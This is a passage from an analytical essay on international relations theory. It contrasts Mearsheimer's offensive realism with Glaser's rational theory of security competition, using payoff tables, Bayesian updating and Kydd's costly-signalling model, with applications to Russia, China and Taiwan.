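Brooks (1997) made an early and influential objection in *Dueling Realisms*. He asked whether states respond to the mere possibility of war or to its probability. On his reading, realists such as Waltz and Mearsheimer say states respond to the possibility, because war is so destructive, no state can be sure of another's intentions, and each has only its own preparations to protect it. Brooks accepts that all of this may be true but denies that it proves their view. Armies are expensive, and a state slightly weaker than its neighbours is not usually attacked. When an attack is unlikely, a rational government might therefore spend a little less than complete safety would require.

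Anarchy cannot explain why Norway and Sweden do not arm against each other as India and Pakistan do, because both pairs of states live under it. Brooks concludes that the worst-case premise, not anarchy, "performs the bulk of the explanatory work" in the theory. He finds this ironic because Waltz had criticised older realists such as Hans Morgenthau for tracing war to a human craving for power. A theory in which everyone always prepares for the worst also relies on human nature, but on fear instead of aggression.

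If states always prepare for the worst, they should put military readiness ahead of economic strength whenever the two conflict. According to Brooks, North Korea has done this, and so did the Soviet Union until the mid-1980s. But Britain in the mid-1930s, the Soviet Union in the late 1980s and Ukraine in the 1990s accepted some military danger for the sake of their economies. These cases count against the premise as a description of how all states behave.

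These cases support the premise more as advice than as a description of how states decide. Germany bombed Britain in 1940, and Russia took Crimea from Ukraine in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. But decades of putting the military first left North Korea poor and helped exhaust the Soviet economy. Brooks considered it an open question whether the premise was a useful approximation of how states decide, and he did not call it fatal to the theory.

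Shiping Tang took up the same premise in *Fear in International Politics* (2008), calling it Mearsheimer's sixth assumption. *What is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism?* (Slenzok 2025) adopts that reading. In Tang's formula, other theories treat the threat from a state as the product of its capability, its resolve and its intention to do harm, so a strong state with no wish to attack is no threat. Offensive realism sets intention at one, its highest value, so the threat depends only on capability and resolve.

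Suppose a country has two neighbours with equal resolve, set at one. The first has a capability of 10 and an intention of 0.1, and the second has a capability of 4 and an intention of 0.8. The full formula gives threats of 1 and 3.2, so the country should worry mainly about the weaker neighbour. If intention is fixed at one for both, the threats are 10 and 4, so the country should prepare mainly for an attack by the stronger neighbour, even though that neighbour very probably does not want to attack.

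Tang also corrects Brooks, who had attributed worst-case reasoning to both Waltz and Mearsheimer. Tang finds it only in offensive realism. The correction helps Brooks's larger argument because defensive realists also accept anarchy and uncertain intentions, yet give much milder advice. Those two premises therefore cannot by themselves lead to the advice to assume the worst.

In *Tragedy*, Mearsheimer says that how much states fear a rival varies, chiefly with its power, so it is wrong to charge him with claiming that they fear everyone equally. States fear a strong neighbour more than a weak one. They are less afraid of a rival across an ocean, or of one that they could still destroy with nuclear weapons after it had struck first. In Tang's terms, however, all of this variation comes from capability.

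Slenzok offers Canada as a counterexample. Canadians know, though not for certain, that the Americans will not overrun them any time soon, despite the enormous imbalance of power. The example became less clear-cut in 2025, when President Donald Trump repeatedly said that Canada should become the fifty-first American state. Mearsheimer could reasonably say that this shows how quickly intentions can change. But American military capabilities were much the same as the year before. Canadians became more alarmed because of what Trump said he wanted, which a theory based only on capability has trouble explaining.

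Western Europe is harder to interpret. Mearsheimer's interviewers suggested that France and Germany no longer threaten each other because they have come to trust each other. He replied that the United States protects Western Europe, while other regions have no such protector. He would be comfortable saying that his theory was false if American troops left Europe and little had changed after ten years, but the troops have stayed, so this remains untested.

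### From uncertain to hostile

If intentions were entirely unknowable, a government would have no more reason to call a rival hostile than to call it peaceful. Mearsheimer's case for assuming the worst therefore depends on misplaced trust being more harmful than misplaced suspicion in the case at hand. That is true when misplaced trust leads to conquest and misplaced suspicion only wastes money, but not when suspicion can itself lead to a ruinous war.

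Assuming that a rival is hostile is therefore not the same as maximin, although people often confuse the two. In the earlier example, restraint was the maximin choice once arming could frighten a peaceful rival into war. A government that takes hostility for granted never considers that possibility, so it arms. It believes it has prepared for the worst, but it has overlooked the worst outcome, which is a war provoked by its own arming.

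Slenzok, following earlier critics, counts five bids for regional hegemony in Mearsheimer's book. Napoleonic France, Germany under Wilhelm II, Nazi Germany and imperial Japan all failed, and most of them brought disaster on themselves. Only the United States succeeded, and its neighbours were unusually weak. Trying to become a hegemon is therefore risky, even if being one may be very safe. An essay published by E-International Relations makes the same distinction.

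Mearsheimer maintains that these governments calculated rationally, and admits that his theory would not hold if they had not. A gamble can be rational and still fail, and five cases are too few to estimate the odds reliably. Still, a policy that ruined most of those who tried it is an odd choice for a state whose first concern is to survive. The policy also doesn't follow directly from assuming the worst. A government could suspect every neighbour of planning an attack and respond by building fortifications and finding allies. Suspicion would lead it to expand only if it also believed that expansion would make it safer, and defensive realists deny that this is usually so.

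Slenzok argues that the theory is also inconsistent. Mearsheimer's rational states consider what other states prefer and how they will react. Slenzok says they cannot do this if preferences are unknowable, and that if preferences can be known, peaceful states can show that they are peaceful. But a government can be confident that a rival will fight if invaded and still have no idea whether the rival wants some of its territory. Slenzok is right, though, that "uncertain" does not mean "unknowable". People who lend money or hire someone are uncertain about the other person's intentions, and they form judgements that are sometimes wrong. Mearsheimer's reason why governments should not do the same is that their survival is at stake.

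### How much survival is worth

Mearsheimer holds that survival is a state's first goal because a state that no longer exists cannot pursue any others. In 2025 he wrote that concerns about survival almost always override concerns about prosperity when the two conflict, "since you cannot prosper if you do not survive". In *How States Think* (2023), he and Rosato define a rational state partly as one that ranks survival above its other goals.

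Slenzok objects that the theory treats security as a good that no amount of anything else can replace. Health is also a condition for almost everything people want to do, but nobody gives up every pleasure to improve it slightly. Economists explain this by diminishing marginal utility: each additional unit of a good is worth less than the one before. A state with no army may value its first division enormously, but a state that can already defeat any likely attacker may gain less from another division than from the hospitals it could build with the money. Slenzok thinks rational leaders might well settle for the security of a regional power such as Turkey and spend the rest of their resources on something else. Snyder's review had likewise traced the theory's aggressive conclusions to its assumption about how highly states value security.

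A defender of Mearsheimer could reply that the theory permits choices at the margin as long as they do not endanger the state. But most real choices are marginal. A government usually decides whether to spend somewhat more to make an unlikely danger somewhat less likely, and rarely has to choose between survival and prosperity. It cannot work out how much to spend from the fact that a state must survive in order to prosper.

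Mearsheimer's definition of survival makes the difficulty worse. A state survives, he writes, if it keeps its territory, population and resources and can run its own affairs at home and abroad. He chose this wide definition because states fight over much less than their own destruction. But the argument that mistakes can be fatal depends on a narrow definition. Losing a border province counts as a failure to survive in the wide sense, and plenty of countries have lost one and recovered. Mearsheimer's own examples of destroyed states are Imperial Japan and Nazi Germany, yet within a generation Japan and West Germany were among the richest countries in the world. The wide definition therefore covers losses of very different sizes, and some of them can be weighed against other goals. These recoveries are still no reason to be relaxed about defeat, since the people of both countries suffered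 terribly and the victors could have treated them far worse.

It is also not obvious whose survival is at stake. James Fearon, whom Slenzok cites, observed that a firm may gain from merging with a larger one, so the wish to stay independent does not follow from competition alone. Mearsheimer and Rosato answer that people are social animals who depend on their group, and that political entities, unlike businesses, "exist in order to exist". Slenzok replies that defending a nation often requires some of its members to die, so individuals cannot put both their own survival and the nation's first. He adds that the leaders who choose a war seldom die in it. Many people do care deeply about their country's independence, which gives Mearsheimer and Rosato's answer some force. But that concern reflects nationalism, which varies between times and places, so it is a less certain foundation than the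 logic of anarchy alone.

### Rationality when nobody knows the odds

*How States Think* also disputes the idea that governments should weigh outcomes by their likelihood. Many scholars judge a decision rational if it maximises expected utility, which is the sum of how much the decision-maker values each possible outcome, weighted by its likelihood. Mearsheimer and Rosato think this works well where reliable data are plentiful. But they argue that leaders have no basis for the numbers this calculation needs in international politics, which they call "information-deficient and uncertain" in a passage quoted in Law & Liberty's *Adding Aristotle to Foreign Policy*.

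The economist Milton Friedman argued that a theory may treat people as if they calculated, even when they do not, provided that it predicts what they will do. Mearsheimer and Rosato, who want to know how leaders actually reason, reject this defence, according to a review from the Mises Institute.

Their own test of whether a policy is rational has two parts. Leaders must rely on a credible theory, one with realistic assumptions, sound causal logic and historical evidence behind it. They must also deliberate, so that officials argue over the options before anyone decides. The result does not count, so a rational policy can fail and an irrational one can succeed. By this test, they judge Vladimir Putin's 2022 invasion of Ukraine rational and the American decision to invade Iraq in 2003 irrational, because, as a review in The American Conservative reports, the Bush administration relied on theories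 that were not credible and did not deliberate properly.

*How Political Psychologists Think* (2024) considers much of this unfair to political psychology. It argues that psychologists who revise particular assumptions in a model of choice are not rejecting rationality altogether. It also finds conceptual problems in basing rationality on credible theories. One practical problem is that a government can usually find more than one credible theory. In a conversation with Anatol Lieven that The American Conservative published, Mearsheimer said that different theories lead to different policies. He disagreed with NATO's expansion but treated the decision as the product of a rival theory, and had "no question" that Russia's resistance to it was rational too.

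This makes it hard to defend the claim in *Tragedy* that states must assume the worst. Suppose a government adopts defensive realism, debates the evidence at length and decides that its rival is probably frightened. Defensive realism has a clear causal logic and a good deal of historical support, so the government would seem to pass the 2023 test of rationality. Yet according to *Tragedy*, it has made an error that could destroy it. Mearsheimer can still say, as he does, that offensive realism is the better theory, but he has to show this with evidence about how rivals behave rather than by claiming that no rational state could choose otherwise.

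Even if the criticism of expected utility is correct, it does not follow that states must assume the worst. Leaders who cannot put a single number on the chance of an attack can often still place it within a range, which may be enough for a decision, as with Sunstein's bounded uncertainty.

### Fear of an unlikely war

Mearsheimer makes rough judgements of this kind himself. In *War and International Politics* he says great powers are unlikely to fight each other because industry and nationalism have made war so deadly. War is especially unlikely between states whose nuclear weapons could survive a first strike, although he thinks they might still fight a conventional war or use a few nuclear weapons to gain a bargaining advantage. He argues that war still dominates international politics. In his view, people worry constantly about a small chance of violent death because it would be so horrible,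 and leaders responsible for a whole country worry in the same way.

In the 2026 exchange, Goddard and colleagues argued that if great-power war is as improbable as Mearsheimer conceded, its influence on what states do must depend on circumstances. They added that leaders preoccupied with such a war may overlook the economic and diplomatic tools that could help prevent it. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 after years of competing with the United States and the European Union over Ukraine, mostly through trade, aid and propaganda. Mearsheimer replied that even an unlikely war commands attention when its consequences would be so horrendous. He also said that his article was about how the possibility of war shapes behaviour, not what causes wars.

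Mearsheimer's reply convincingly explains why states pay attention to unlikely dangers. It is a much weaker guide to policy, because he is implicitly using expected-value reasoning, multiplying a small chance by an enormous loss, and the same reasoning must apply to the dangers of competing. He accepts that states face a security dilemma. If a build-up makes a great-power war even slightly more likely, the horror of such a war counts against the build-up as well as in favour of it.

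When advising on particular rivals, Mearsheimer has weighed the dangers on both sides. His interviewers asked whether his own logic had justified invading Iraq, since nobody could be certain that an Iraqi nuclear weapon would not reach terrorists in ten or fifteen years. He answered that in an ideal world only the United States would have nuclear weapons, but that he had done a "cost-benefit analysis" and found containment far superior to a preventive war. He thought it highly unlikely that Saddam Hussein would give such a weapon to a group he could not control, because the Americans might destroy his regime on mere suspicion. He said the same calculation had applied to the Soviet Union and China during the Cold War, and he expected it to apply to Iran and North Korea.

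## The argument for weighing a rival's likely motives

When Mearsheimer advised against invading Iraq, he relied on a judgement about what Saddam Hussein would be willing to do. Glaser thinks governments should make such judgements about all their rivals, and spent some fifteen years working out how to combine these judgements with facts about weapons and geography. He accepts that the international system is anarchic and that states must protect themselves, but concludes that a state seeking only security should compete under some conditions and cooperate under others.

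### Cooperation as self-help

Glaser first set out this view at length in "Realists as Optimists: Cooperation as Self-Help" (1994/95), a response to Waltz. As Glaser later summarised the dispute, Waltz held that states under anarchy tend not to cooperate because they fear others will exploit them, for instance by cheating on agreements. Glaser answered that restraint could still be a state's best option, because competition is dangerous too. A state can lose an arms race, and even one that keeps pace may end up facing forces better suited to a surprise attack. A government that cares only about its own safety must therefore weigh the risk that a partner will cheat against the risks of an arms race.

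One of Glaser's examples is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. Each deterred the other by being able to retaliate after a nuclear attack. An effective missile defence could have removed one side's ability to retaliate, and that side would have built more missiles to get through. The treaty essentially banned such defences. Each government could accept it without believing that the other was friendly, as long as it preferred the treaty, with some risk of cheating, to an arms race that could make a first strike tempting in a crisis.

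Copeland (2011) calls Glaser's work of this period "contingent realism". The name fits because Glaser's advice depends on a state's circumstances, whereas Mearsheimer's is much the same for every great power.

### Motives, material conditions and information

In *Rational Theory of International Politics*, Glaser sorted those circumstances into three groups. He summarised them the next year in his university's magazine, GW Research (2011).

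Glaser considers three groups of factors. The first is the state's own motives, whether security or greed. The second is its material situation, including power, which he defines as the resources a state can draw on to build forces. He calls it a grave mistake to consider power alone. A wide sea or a nuclear arsenal that could survive an attack may let a weaker state defend itself against a much richer one. The third is information, above all what the state knows about its rival's motives.

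| | Favours cooperation | Favours competition |
|---|---|---|
| **The state's own motives** | It wants only security | It wants to expand |
| **Power** | It would struggle to win an arms race | It could win an arms race |
| **Offence and defence** | Defence is easier, and defensive forces add little ability to attack | Attack is easier, or the same forces serve for both |
| **Information about the rival** | The rival probably wants only security | The rival is probably greedy |

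No single row determines whether a state should arm or show restraint. A state that can defend itself easily risks less by misjudging its rival, so it may show restraint even towards one that is quite likely to be greedy. If attack is easy, even a small chance of greed may justify arming. In terms of the earlier payoff table, the material situation largely determines the losses in each cell, and information determines the probability of hostility. Glaser's theory works much like expected-value reasoning, though he did not write it as a formula.

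Mearsheimer also takes account of oceans and nuclear weapons, so his main disagreement with Glaser is about information. Glaser accepts that a state will usually be uncertain whether its rival is greedy, but he denies that it therefore knows nothing or sees all states alike. The United States worries far more about the prospect of an Iranian nuclear weapon than about Britain's existing arsenal, because it is confident that Britain wants only security. During the Cold War, American hawks wanted stronger forces to deter a Soviet Union they thought was bent on expansion, while doves thought that insecurity drove Soviet policy and wanted to reduce Soviet fears.

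Glaser (2003), in *Structural Realism in a more complex world*, pointed out that theories about the pressures of anarchy already depend on motives, although some realists say such theories should leave them out. Without uncertainty about motives, states that wanted only security would have no reason to race. Mearsheimer agrees, but he treats this uncertainty as fixed, while Glaser treats it as varying from one rival to another. If uncertainty can cause competition, it is reasonable to expect more uncertainty to cause more competition.

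Glaser used this idea to explain why Japan and the major powers of Western Europe did not join forces against the United States after the Cold War, when it was far stronger than any of them. The political scientist William Wohlforth had argued that they did not try because they could not have succeeded. Glaser added that they saw no need to, because they were confident that the United States had no ambitions that could lead to war with them. He argued that a more unified Europe would have had the resources to match American power, and that fear of an aggressive America would have been a strong incentive to unite. The case does not decide between the two explanations, since both predict the same outcome, but it fits poorly with a theory in which strength alone makes a country threatening.

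### How arming can make a state less safe

New weapons may frighten a peaceful rival into arming, seizing territory as a buffer or attacking first. They may also change what the rival believes about the state that bought them.

Jervis had suggested that governments often cannot infer a rival's motives from its weapons, and so tend to assume the worst. Glaser (1997), in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, called this a logical error. If greedy and peaceful states would buy the same weapons, the purchase gives no information about motives, so a rival should not change its opinion of the buyer's motives. He added that states should not assume the worst under uncertainty, because doing so can support policies that are "too competitive/provocative".

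A rational rival can still become more suspicious, provided it thinks the other state may already have felt safe. Suppose a country adds ten divisions to its army. Its neighbour can put this down to fear rather than greed if the country felt threatened, but if the country already felt secure, the divisions look like preparation for conquest. Since the neighbour doesn't know which is true, it should consider the country somewhat more likely to be greedy. The political scientist Andrew Kydd worked out this reasoning mathematically.

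Glaser sees this pattern in the American "pivot to Asia" under President Obama. As China's conventional forces grew, the United States moved more of its own forces to the region. Chinese leaders believed the Americans already had more than enough forces there for their stated purposes, so they took the move as a sign of hostility.

A rival may also become alarmed without concluding that the other state is greedy. In a note to the 1997 article, Glaser observes that the rival might instead decide that the state demands a very high level of security, which could make that state harder to deter. This is a particular problem for a government that openly plans for the worst, because its neighbours may believe that it does not want their land and still fear what it would do to feel completely safe.

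The payoff table can show how much such reactions matter. Suppose arming frightens a quarter of peaceful rivals into attacking, and that the loss is 100 if they attack, instead of the 20 lost on unneeded weapons if they don't.

| | Rival is hostile | Rival is not hostile |
|---|---|---|
| **Restraint** | 100 | 0 |
| **Arming** | 30 | 20 if the rival stays calm, 100 if it attacks out of fear; 40 on average |

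The average of 40 comes from 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 100. If *p* is the probability that the rival is hostile, arming now has an expected loss of 30*p* + 40(1 − *p*), or 40 − 10*p*. Restraint still has an expected loss of 100*p*. The two are equal when 110*p* = 40, so the break-even probability rises from 0.22 to 0.36.

A government that puts the chance of hostility at 0.30 should have armed under the original table. It should now show restraint, because the expected loss is 30 for restraint and 37 for arming. A government that assumed its rival was hostile would still arm.

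When hostility is unlikely enough, arming even makes the worst outcome, a loss of 100, more likely. If *p* is 0.10, restraint brings a 10% chance of that loss. Arming brings a 22.5% chance, because a quarter of the 90% of rivals that are peaceful will attack. Arming raises the chance whenever *p* is below 0.20, so a government that cared only about avoiding the worst outcome should hold back in that range. Between 0.20 and 0.36, arming makes a loss of 100 less likely but is still worse on average.

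The result depends on how many peaceful rivals would attack if the government armed, and the figure of one in four is invented. If arming provoked one in ten, the break-even probability of hostility would be 0.29, and if it provoked half, it would be 0.46. Even if every peaceful rival attacked, the government should arm once the probability of hostility exceeded 0.59, because arming still saves 70 against a hostile rival. The risk of provocation therefore means a government needs stronger evidence of hostility before arming, but it doesn't rule out arming.

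Weapons may also deter less than assumed in the table. The economists Benmelech and Monteiro found that even sharp increases in military spending increase deterrence only modestly. Weapons that fail to prevent a war can still limit its damage. But if arming reduced the loss from a hostile rival only to 60, and still provoked a quarter of peaceful rivals, the break-even probability would be 0.50.

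An arms race can also leave both sides worse off without a war. In the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union put several warheads on each missile and could aim each warhead at a different target. Suppose, to simplify, that each side has 100 missiles and needs two warheads to destroy an enemy missile in its silo. With one warhead per missile, an attacker could destroy only 50 missiles by firing all of its own. With ten, it could destroy all 100 by firing 20, and would have 80 left. Both sides would have more weapons than before but would be easier to disarm. Glaser argues that the two countries would have been safer if neither had deployed such missiles, and that an agreement to ban them would also have eased Cold War tensions.

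### When Glaser recommends competition

Glaser advises restraint only in some circumstances. If a rival is probably greedy, he recommends deterring it. He also accepts that competition, and even war, can be the best strategy for a state that wants only security. This can be so when attacking is easy, when preparations for defence look like preparations for attack, and when the state has little reason to think its rival peaceful. Restraint might then leave the state exposed without reassuring its rival.

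In *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?* (2004), Glaser asks whether an arms build-up is the best way for a state to protect itself and its other vital interests. If it is, a war that follows does not prove that the state should have held back, since it might have fared worse without the weapons.

A state that wants only security may also have good reasons to buy offensive weapons. Glaser lists four, following Jervis. Offence may have a large advantage over defence, or the state may have promised to protect distant allies. It may need to retake territory lost at the start of a war. And the threat of a counter-attack may help deter the enemy from starting a war.

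Such a state may even have reason to expand. Two security-seeking states usually face what game theorists call a Stag Hunt, in which each likes mutual restraint best and competes only if it expects the other to compete. But if the rival is greedy, taking its territory or weakening it may make the state safer, so the state may prefer to compete whatever the rival does, as in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Glaser also accepts that no government can rule out a rival becoming greedier later.

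These concessions bring Glaser's advice close to Mearsheimer's when a rival is strong, near and probably greedy. The two disagree about how often great powers face such a rival. Glaser concludes that three major arms races were mistakes: Germany's naval race with Britain before the First World War, Japan's naval race with the United States from the 1930s, and the American decision to deploy multiple-warhead missiles. In his view, each reduced the security of the state that chose it, and better alternatives were available.

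### Mearsheimer's two objections

In *Realists as Idealists*, his contribution to a *Security Studies* symposium on Glaser's book, Mearsheimer (2011) praised the book's logic. He did not think the offence-defence balance was a useful concept, and he doubted that states could signal their intentions meaningfully. But for the sake of argument he set aside these deeper disagreements, accepted both the theory and Glaser's view that great powers have often behaved recklessly, and asked how useful the theory would be.

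Mearsheimer objected that Glaser prescribes how states should behave without explaining how they do behave. Glaser describes his book as "a prescriptive, normative theory", and if great powers have often ignored such advice, something must change before they start to follow it. Other defensive realists explain what that might be. Jack Snyder, for instance, argues that states pursue foolish foreign policies when powerful interest groups trade favours, and that democracies are less prone to this. Anyone who accepts this can hope that the spread of democracy will make states more careful. Glaser offers no comparable explanation, so Mearsheimer thought Glaser would have to win over foreign policy elites across the world and keep them persuaded.

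Mearsheimer's other objection is that the first state to take the advice would still face reckless countries, whereas Glaser's theory prescribes a strategy for a state "facing a rational adversary". Reckless states are harder to deter because they may start wars that rational ones would avoid. Allies may also arrive late or behave foolishly. Mearsheimer concludes that the first state should try to become the strongest power in the system, though not a hegemon, and should take risks to gain or keep that position. He adds that this state should seriously consider preventive war against a rising power that might one day foolishly seek hegemony.

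Glaser replied in the same issue with *Defending RTIP Without Offending Unnecessarily* (RTIP stands for the book's title). He had addressed foolish states in his 2003 essay, where he wrote that when governments misjudge their situation, a theory of rational states needs a complementary theory to explain the misjudgement. The rational theory then explains how states interact given their mistaken beliefs. Glaser has also presented his theory as a way to explain the past as well as guide policy, and in the book he applies it to the end of the Cold War and to Hitler's attempt to dominate Europe.

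Mearsheimer is right that Glaser's theory leaves much of the explaining to other theories. That is a limitation for a historian who wants to know why Germany built its fleet, but it matters less to a government deciding whether to build one, because advice can be sound even if few governments follow it. Mearsheimer also needs a second theory for some cases. He and Rosato judge the American decision to invade Iraq irrational, so they cannot explain it by supposing that states respond sensibly to anarchy.

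The objection about reckless rivals is more serious, because a government cannot assume that its opponents are rational. It changes the estimates used in the decision, but not the method. A reckless rival is more likely to attack a state that shows restraint, which raises the probability of hostility. But Mearsheimer also says that if the first mover goes on the offensive, there is a good chance that reckless states will feel more threatened and become more aggressive. That raises the break-even probability.

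Suppose recklessness raises the chance of hostility from 0.30 to 0.45, and the share of other rivals that arming would provoke from a quarter to a half. The expected loss is then 45 from restraint and 46.5 from arming, so restraint is slightly better, but slightly different numbers would favor arming. The existence of reckless states therefore does not by itself justify a bid for superiority. Mearsheimer would have to show that superiority deters such states more often than it provokes them.

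His advice on preventive war goes further than his argument supports. A preventive war brings definite losses now to avoid the possible folly of a state that has not yet acted foolishly. He is again assuming the worst, this time about whether a rival will be sensible.

### Arming without doubt about motives

Mearsheimer and Glaser treat uncertainty about rivals as a central cause of security competition. In *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, Fearon (2018) describes how states can spend heavily on weapons even without this uncertainty. A state cannot use the money it spends on its army for anything else, so it values a heavily armed peace less than a lightly armed one. As peace loses value, war becomes more attractive, since victory might remove the need to arm. The state's neighbour must then arm more to deter it, which makes peace worth less to the neighbour too.

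To illustrate this feedback, suppose each of two states needs to spend 10 units to deter a rival that spends nothing, plus half a unit for every unit the rival spends. If the first state spends 10, the second needs 15. The first then needs 17.5, the second needs 18.75, and both keep increasing their spending until they reach 20. Each ends up spending twice what it would have needed against an unarmed rival, although neither has misjudged what the other wants.

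This limits what Glaser's approach can achieve. Better information about motives may prevent wars that begin in misunderstanding, but it will not remove the cost of deterring a state that would attack if it expected to gain. Fearon's argument does not support worst-case planning, though. If excessive caution led one state in the example to spend 10 more than it needed at every step, its spending would settle at about 33 and its rival's at about 27. Because the rival would also spend more in response, the precaution would end up costing the first state more than the original 10.

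In *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Trager (2024) extends Fearon's model and challenges another part of Glaser's theory. Trager uses the model and several historical examples to argue that a greater offensive advantage can lead to better outcomes under certain conditions, whereas most scholars expect the world to become more dangerous as attack becomes easier. If this argument is right, a government can't tell from the offence-defence balance alone whether its situation is getting worse.

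The newest reply from Mearsheimer's side rejects Glaser's reliance on that balance altogether. *Competition Under the Security Dilemma* (Rosato 2026) concludes that great powers are always in a security dilemma, which nearly always makes them compete. Even if that is true, competing may not have been wise, since the cases of competition would include Glaser's three flawed arms races. A government that accepted Rosato's finding should expect less from restraint, because its rival would probably compete anyway. It should also be slower to treat a rival's build-up as evidence of greed, because peaceful great powers would be building up too.

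### Russia, China and mixed motives

Offensive and defensive realists disagree about policy as well as theory. In 2003 Glaser noted that offensive realists wanted the United States to slow China's economic growth and keep China militarily inferior. Defensive realists wanted the United States to limit its missile defences and to be cautious about combining its advanced military technology with Japan's.

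By the time of *Fear Factor*, Glaser was stressing that many states are both greedy and insecure. Such a state would behave aggressively even if it were sure that its rivals wanted only security, and it becomes more aggressive when it feels threatened. A strong deterrent discourages it from acting on its greed but may make it more afraid, while restraint may tempt it to act aggressively. Glaser thinks restraint alone would probably be too risky.

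The payoff table supports this judgement unless the danger of provocation is very high. Suppose the rival is certainly greedy, so restraint brings a loss of 100, but is also insecure, so arming provokes it a quarter of the time. Arming then brings a loss of 30 in three cases out of four and 100 in the other, for an average loss of 47.5. That is worse than the loss of 30 in the original table but still less than half the loss from restraint.

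Russia may be both expansionist and insecure. Some analysts attribute its invasion of Ukraine to imperial nationalism and to Putin's beliefs about Ukrainian history. Others blame NATO's expansion and its 2008 promise that Ukraine would eventually join. Glaser suggests that both explanations may be right. On this reading, Russia wanted to control Ukraine before NATO moved towards admitting it, and the prospect of Ukraine's membership then made Russia feel insecure as well.

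If Russia was both greedy and frightened, the West probably never had a good way to prevent the invasion. Giving up NATO expansion might only have delayed it, and admitting Ukraine would have made Russia less secure. In Glaser's view, NATO's policy of holding out the prospect of membership without granting it seems to have combined the drawbacks of both options, because it may have frightened Russia without deterring it. This account is plausible but hard to test, because a purely greedy Russia or a purely frightened one might also have invaded.

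Glaser separates the safety of the US and Chinese homelands from the dispute over Taiwan. The Pacific makes it virtually impossible for either country to invade the other, and both can maintain nuclear forces able to survive an attack and retaliate. Without the Taiwan dispute, he thinks, the two should have little difficulty avoiding security competition. Nuclear policy has remained central to his work. In 2023 he and two colleagues argued that the United States could deter both China and Russia without more missiles. The MIT Center for International Studies' *Faculty and Researchers* page lists a 2026 article on nuclear threats and a forthcoming defence of the theory of the nuclear revolution, which holds that nuclear forces able to survive an attack make great powers much more secure.

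Taiwan is a much harder case. China regards the island as part of its homeland, while the United States rejects the use of force to settle its status and wants to remain able to defend it. Glaser says this is not strictly a security dilemma, because the two governments disagree about the status quo. The dispute also blurs his distinction between greed and security. Chinese officials see unification as protecting territory that is already theirs, but someone who rejects that claim would call it expansion.

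Defensive weapons do not solve the problem either. Anti-ship missiles on Taiwan could not be used to conquer any part of the mainland, but they would make it harder for China to coerce the island and might encourage Taiwan to declare independence. China would therefore find them threatening even if it were sure the United States did not want to attack it.

In 2011, when relations with China were better, GW Research published Glaser's warning that the United States might have to revise its Taiwan policy. In 2015 he went further and proposed a "grand bargain" between the two countries, and in 2021 he argued for reconsidering American commitments in East Asia. By 2024 he saw only bad options. The United States could strengthen its commitment to Taiwan and risk a major war, or stop promising to use force and perhaps invite an invasion. He wrote that there was no option in between. This seems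 too stark, since he also says that the United States could strengthen its commitment in various ways. Some would probably alarm China more than others, even if none removed the underlying dispute.

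## Judging a rival's motives from what it does

Glaser's advice depends on how likely a rival is to be hostile, so a government that follows it has to revise its estimate as the rival acts. It can do this with Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, by comparing how often a hostile state would do what the rival has just done with how often a peaceful state would. The further apart these two figures are, the more the estimate should change.

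Suppose a government puts the probability that its rival is hostile at 0.40. It proposes an arms cut that inspectors can verify, and expects 20% of hostile states and 70% of peaceful ones to accept. Out of 100 such rivals, 40 would be hostile and 8 of those would accept, along with 42 of the 60 peaceful ones. If the rival accepts, the probability that it is hostile therefore falls to 8/50, or 0.16. That is below 0.22, the break-even probability in the original payoff table, so a government that was about to arm should now show restraint.

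| What the rival does | Hostile states that would do it | Peaceful states that would do it | New probability that the rival is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the arms cut | 20% | 70% | 0.16 |
| Refuses the arms cut | 80% | 30% | 0.64 |
| Gives a peaceful speech | 90% | 95% | 0.39 |

The speech hardly changes the estimate, because nearly every hostile leader would give one too. Refusing the cut suggests hostility but doesn't prove it, since 18 of the 50 rivals that would refuse are peaceful. Some of these may fear what inspectors would learn about their defences.

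The government has to guess all these percentages, and scholars who agree on the arithmetic still disagree about whether anyone can guess well enough for the answer to be useful.

### Costly signals and trust

Accepting the cut is better evidence than the speech because it is a costly signal, meaning an action that a hostile state would be less willing to take than a peaceful one. An action can be expensive without being a costly signal. Military parades are expensive, for example, but hostile and peaceful governments both hold them. The same reasoning applies to AI developers that want to show they are careful.

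Andrew Kydd developed the best-known theory of how such signals build trust. Kydd (2000) found that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. He expanded the theory in his book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, explain his model with the following payoffs, in which higher numbers are better:

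| | Other state cooperates | Other state competes |
|---|---|---|
| **Peaceful state cooperates** | 2 | −1 |
| **Peaceful state competes** | 1 | 0 |
| **Hostile state cooperates** | 1 | −1 |
| **Hostile state competes** | 2 | 0 |

Both kinds of state lose 1 if the other state takes advantage of them. But only the hostile state would rather take advantage of a partner than cooperate with it, so the hostile state gives something up when it cooperates.

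Suppose two states each think there is a one-in-three chance that the other is peaceful. If they deal with each other only once, a peaceful state will compete, because its expected payoff is 1/3 from competing and 0 from cooperating, even if every other peaceful state cooperates.

Now suppose the two states deal with each other twice, and a peaceful state cooperates the second time only if both cooperated the first time. A peaceful state that cooperates at the start has a one-in-three chance of gaining 2 twice and a two-in-three chance of losing 1, for an expected payoff of 2/3. Competing at the start still brings 1/3, so it cooperates. A hostile state could cooperate at first and betray its partner later, but its expected payoff would be 1/3, compared with 2/3 for competing immediately. It therefore competes, and after the first round each state knows whether the other is peaceful or hostile.

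Cooperation in the first round shows that a state is peaceful only if that round has suitable stakes. If the first round were a fifth as important as the second, a hostile state would do better by pretending to be peaceful. If it were three times as important, a peaceful state would not dare to cooperate. Kydd proved that suitable stakes always exist, however little the states trust each other at the start, although more suspicious states have to begin with smaller steps.

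But the range of suitable stakes can be very narrow. With the payoffs above and a one-in-three chance that the other state is peaceful, the first round can be anywhere from two-thirds as important as the second to twice as important. If the chance is one in ten, the first round must be between 0.20 and 0.25 times as important as the second. No government can measure the importance of an arms agreement that precisely, so deeply suspicious states could easily choose a first step that is too small to convince the other side or too large to risk.

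Kydd applied his theory to Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader. In 1987 Gorbachev agreed to eliminate a whole class of nuclear missiles, and in 1988 he announced that he would cut Soviet forces by half a million soldiers without waiting for the West to do the same. A Soviet government that planned to attack Western Europe would have been reluctant to give up so much.

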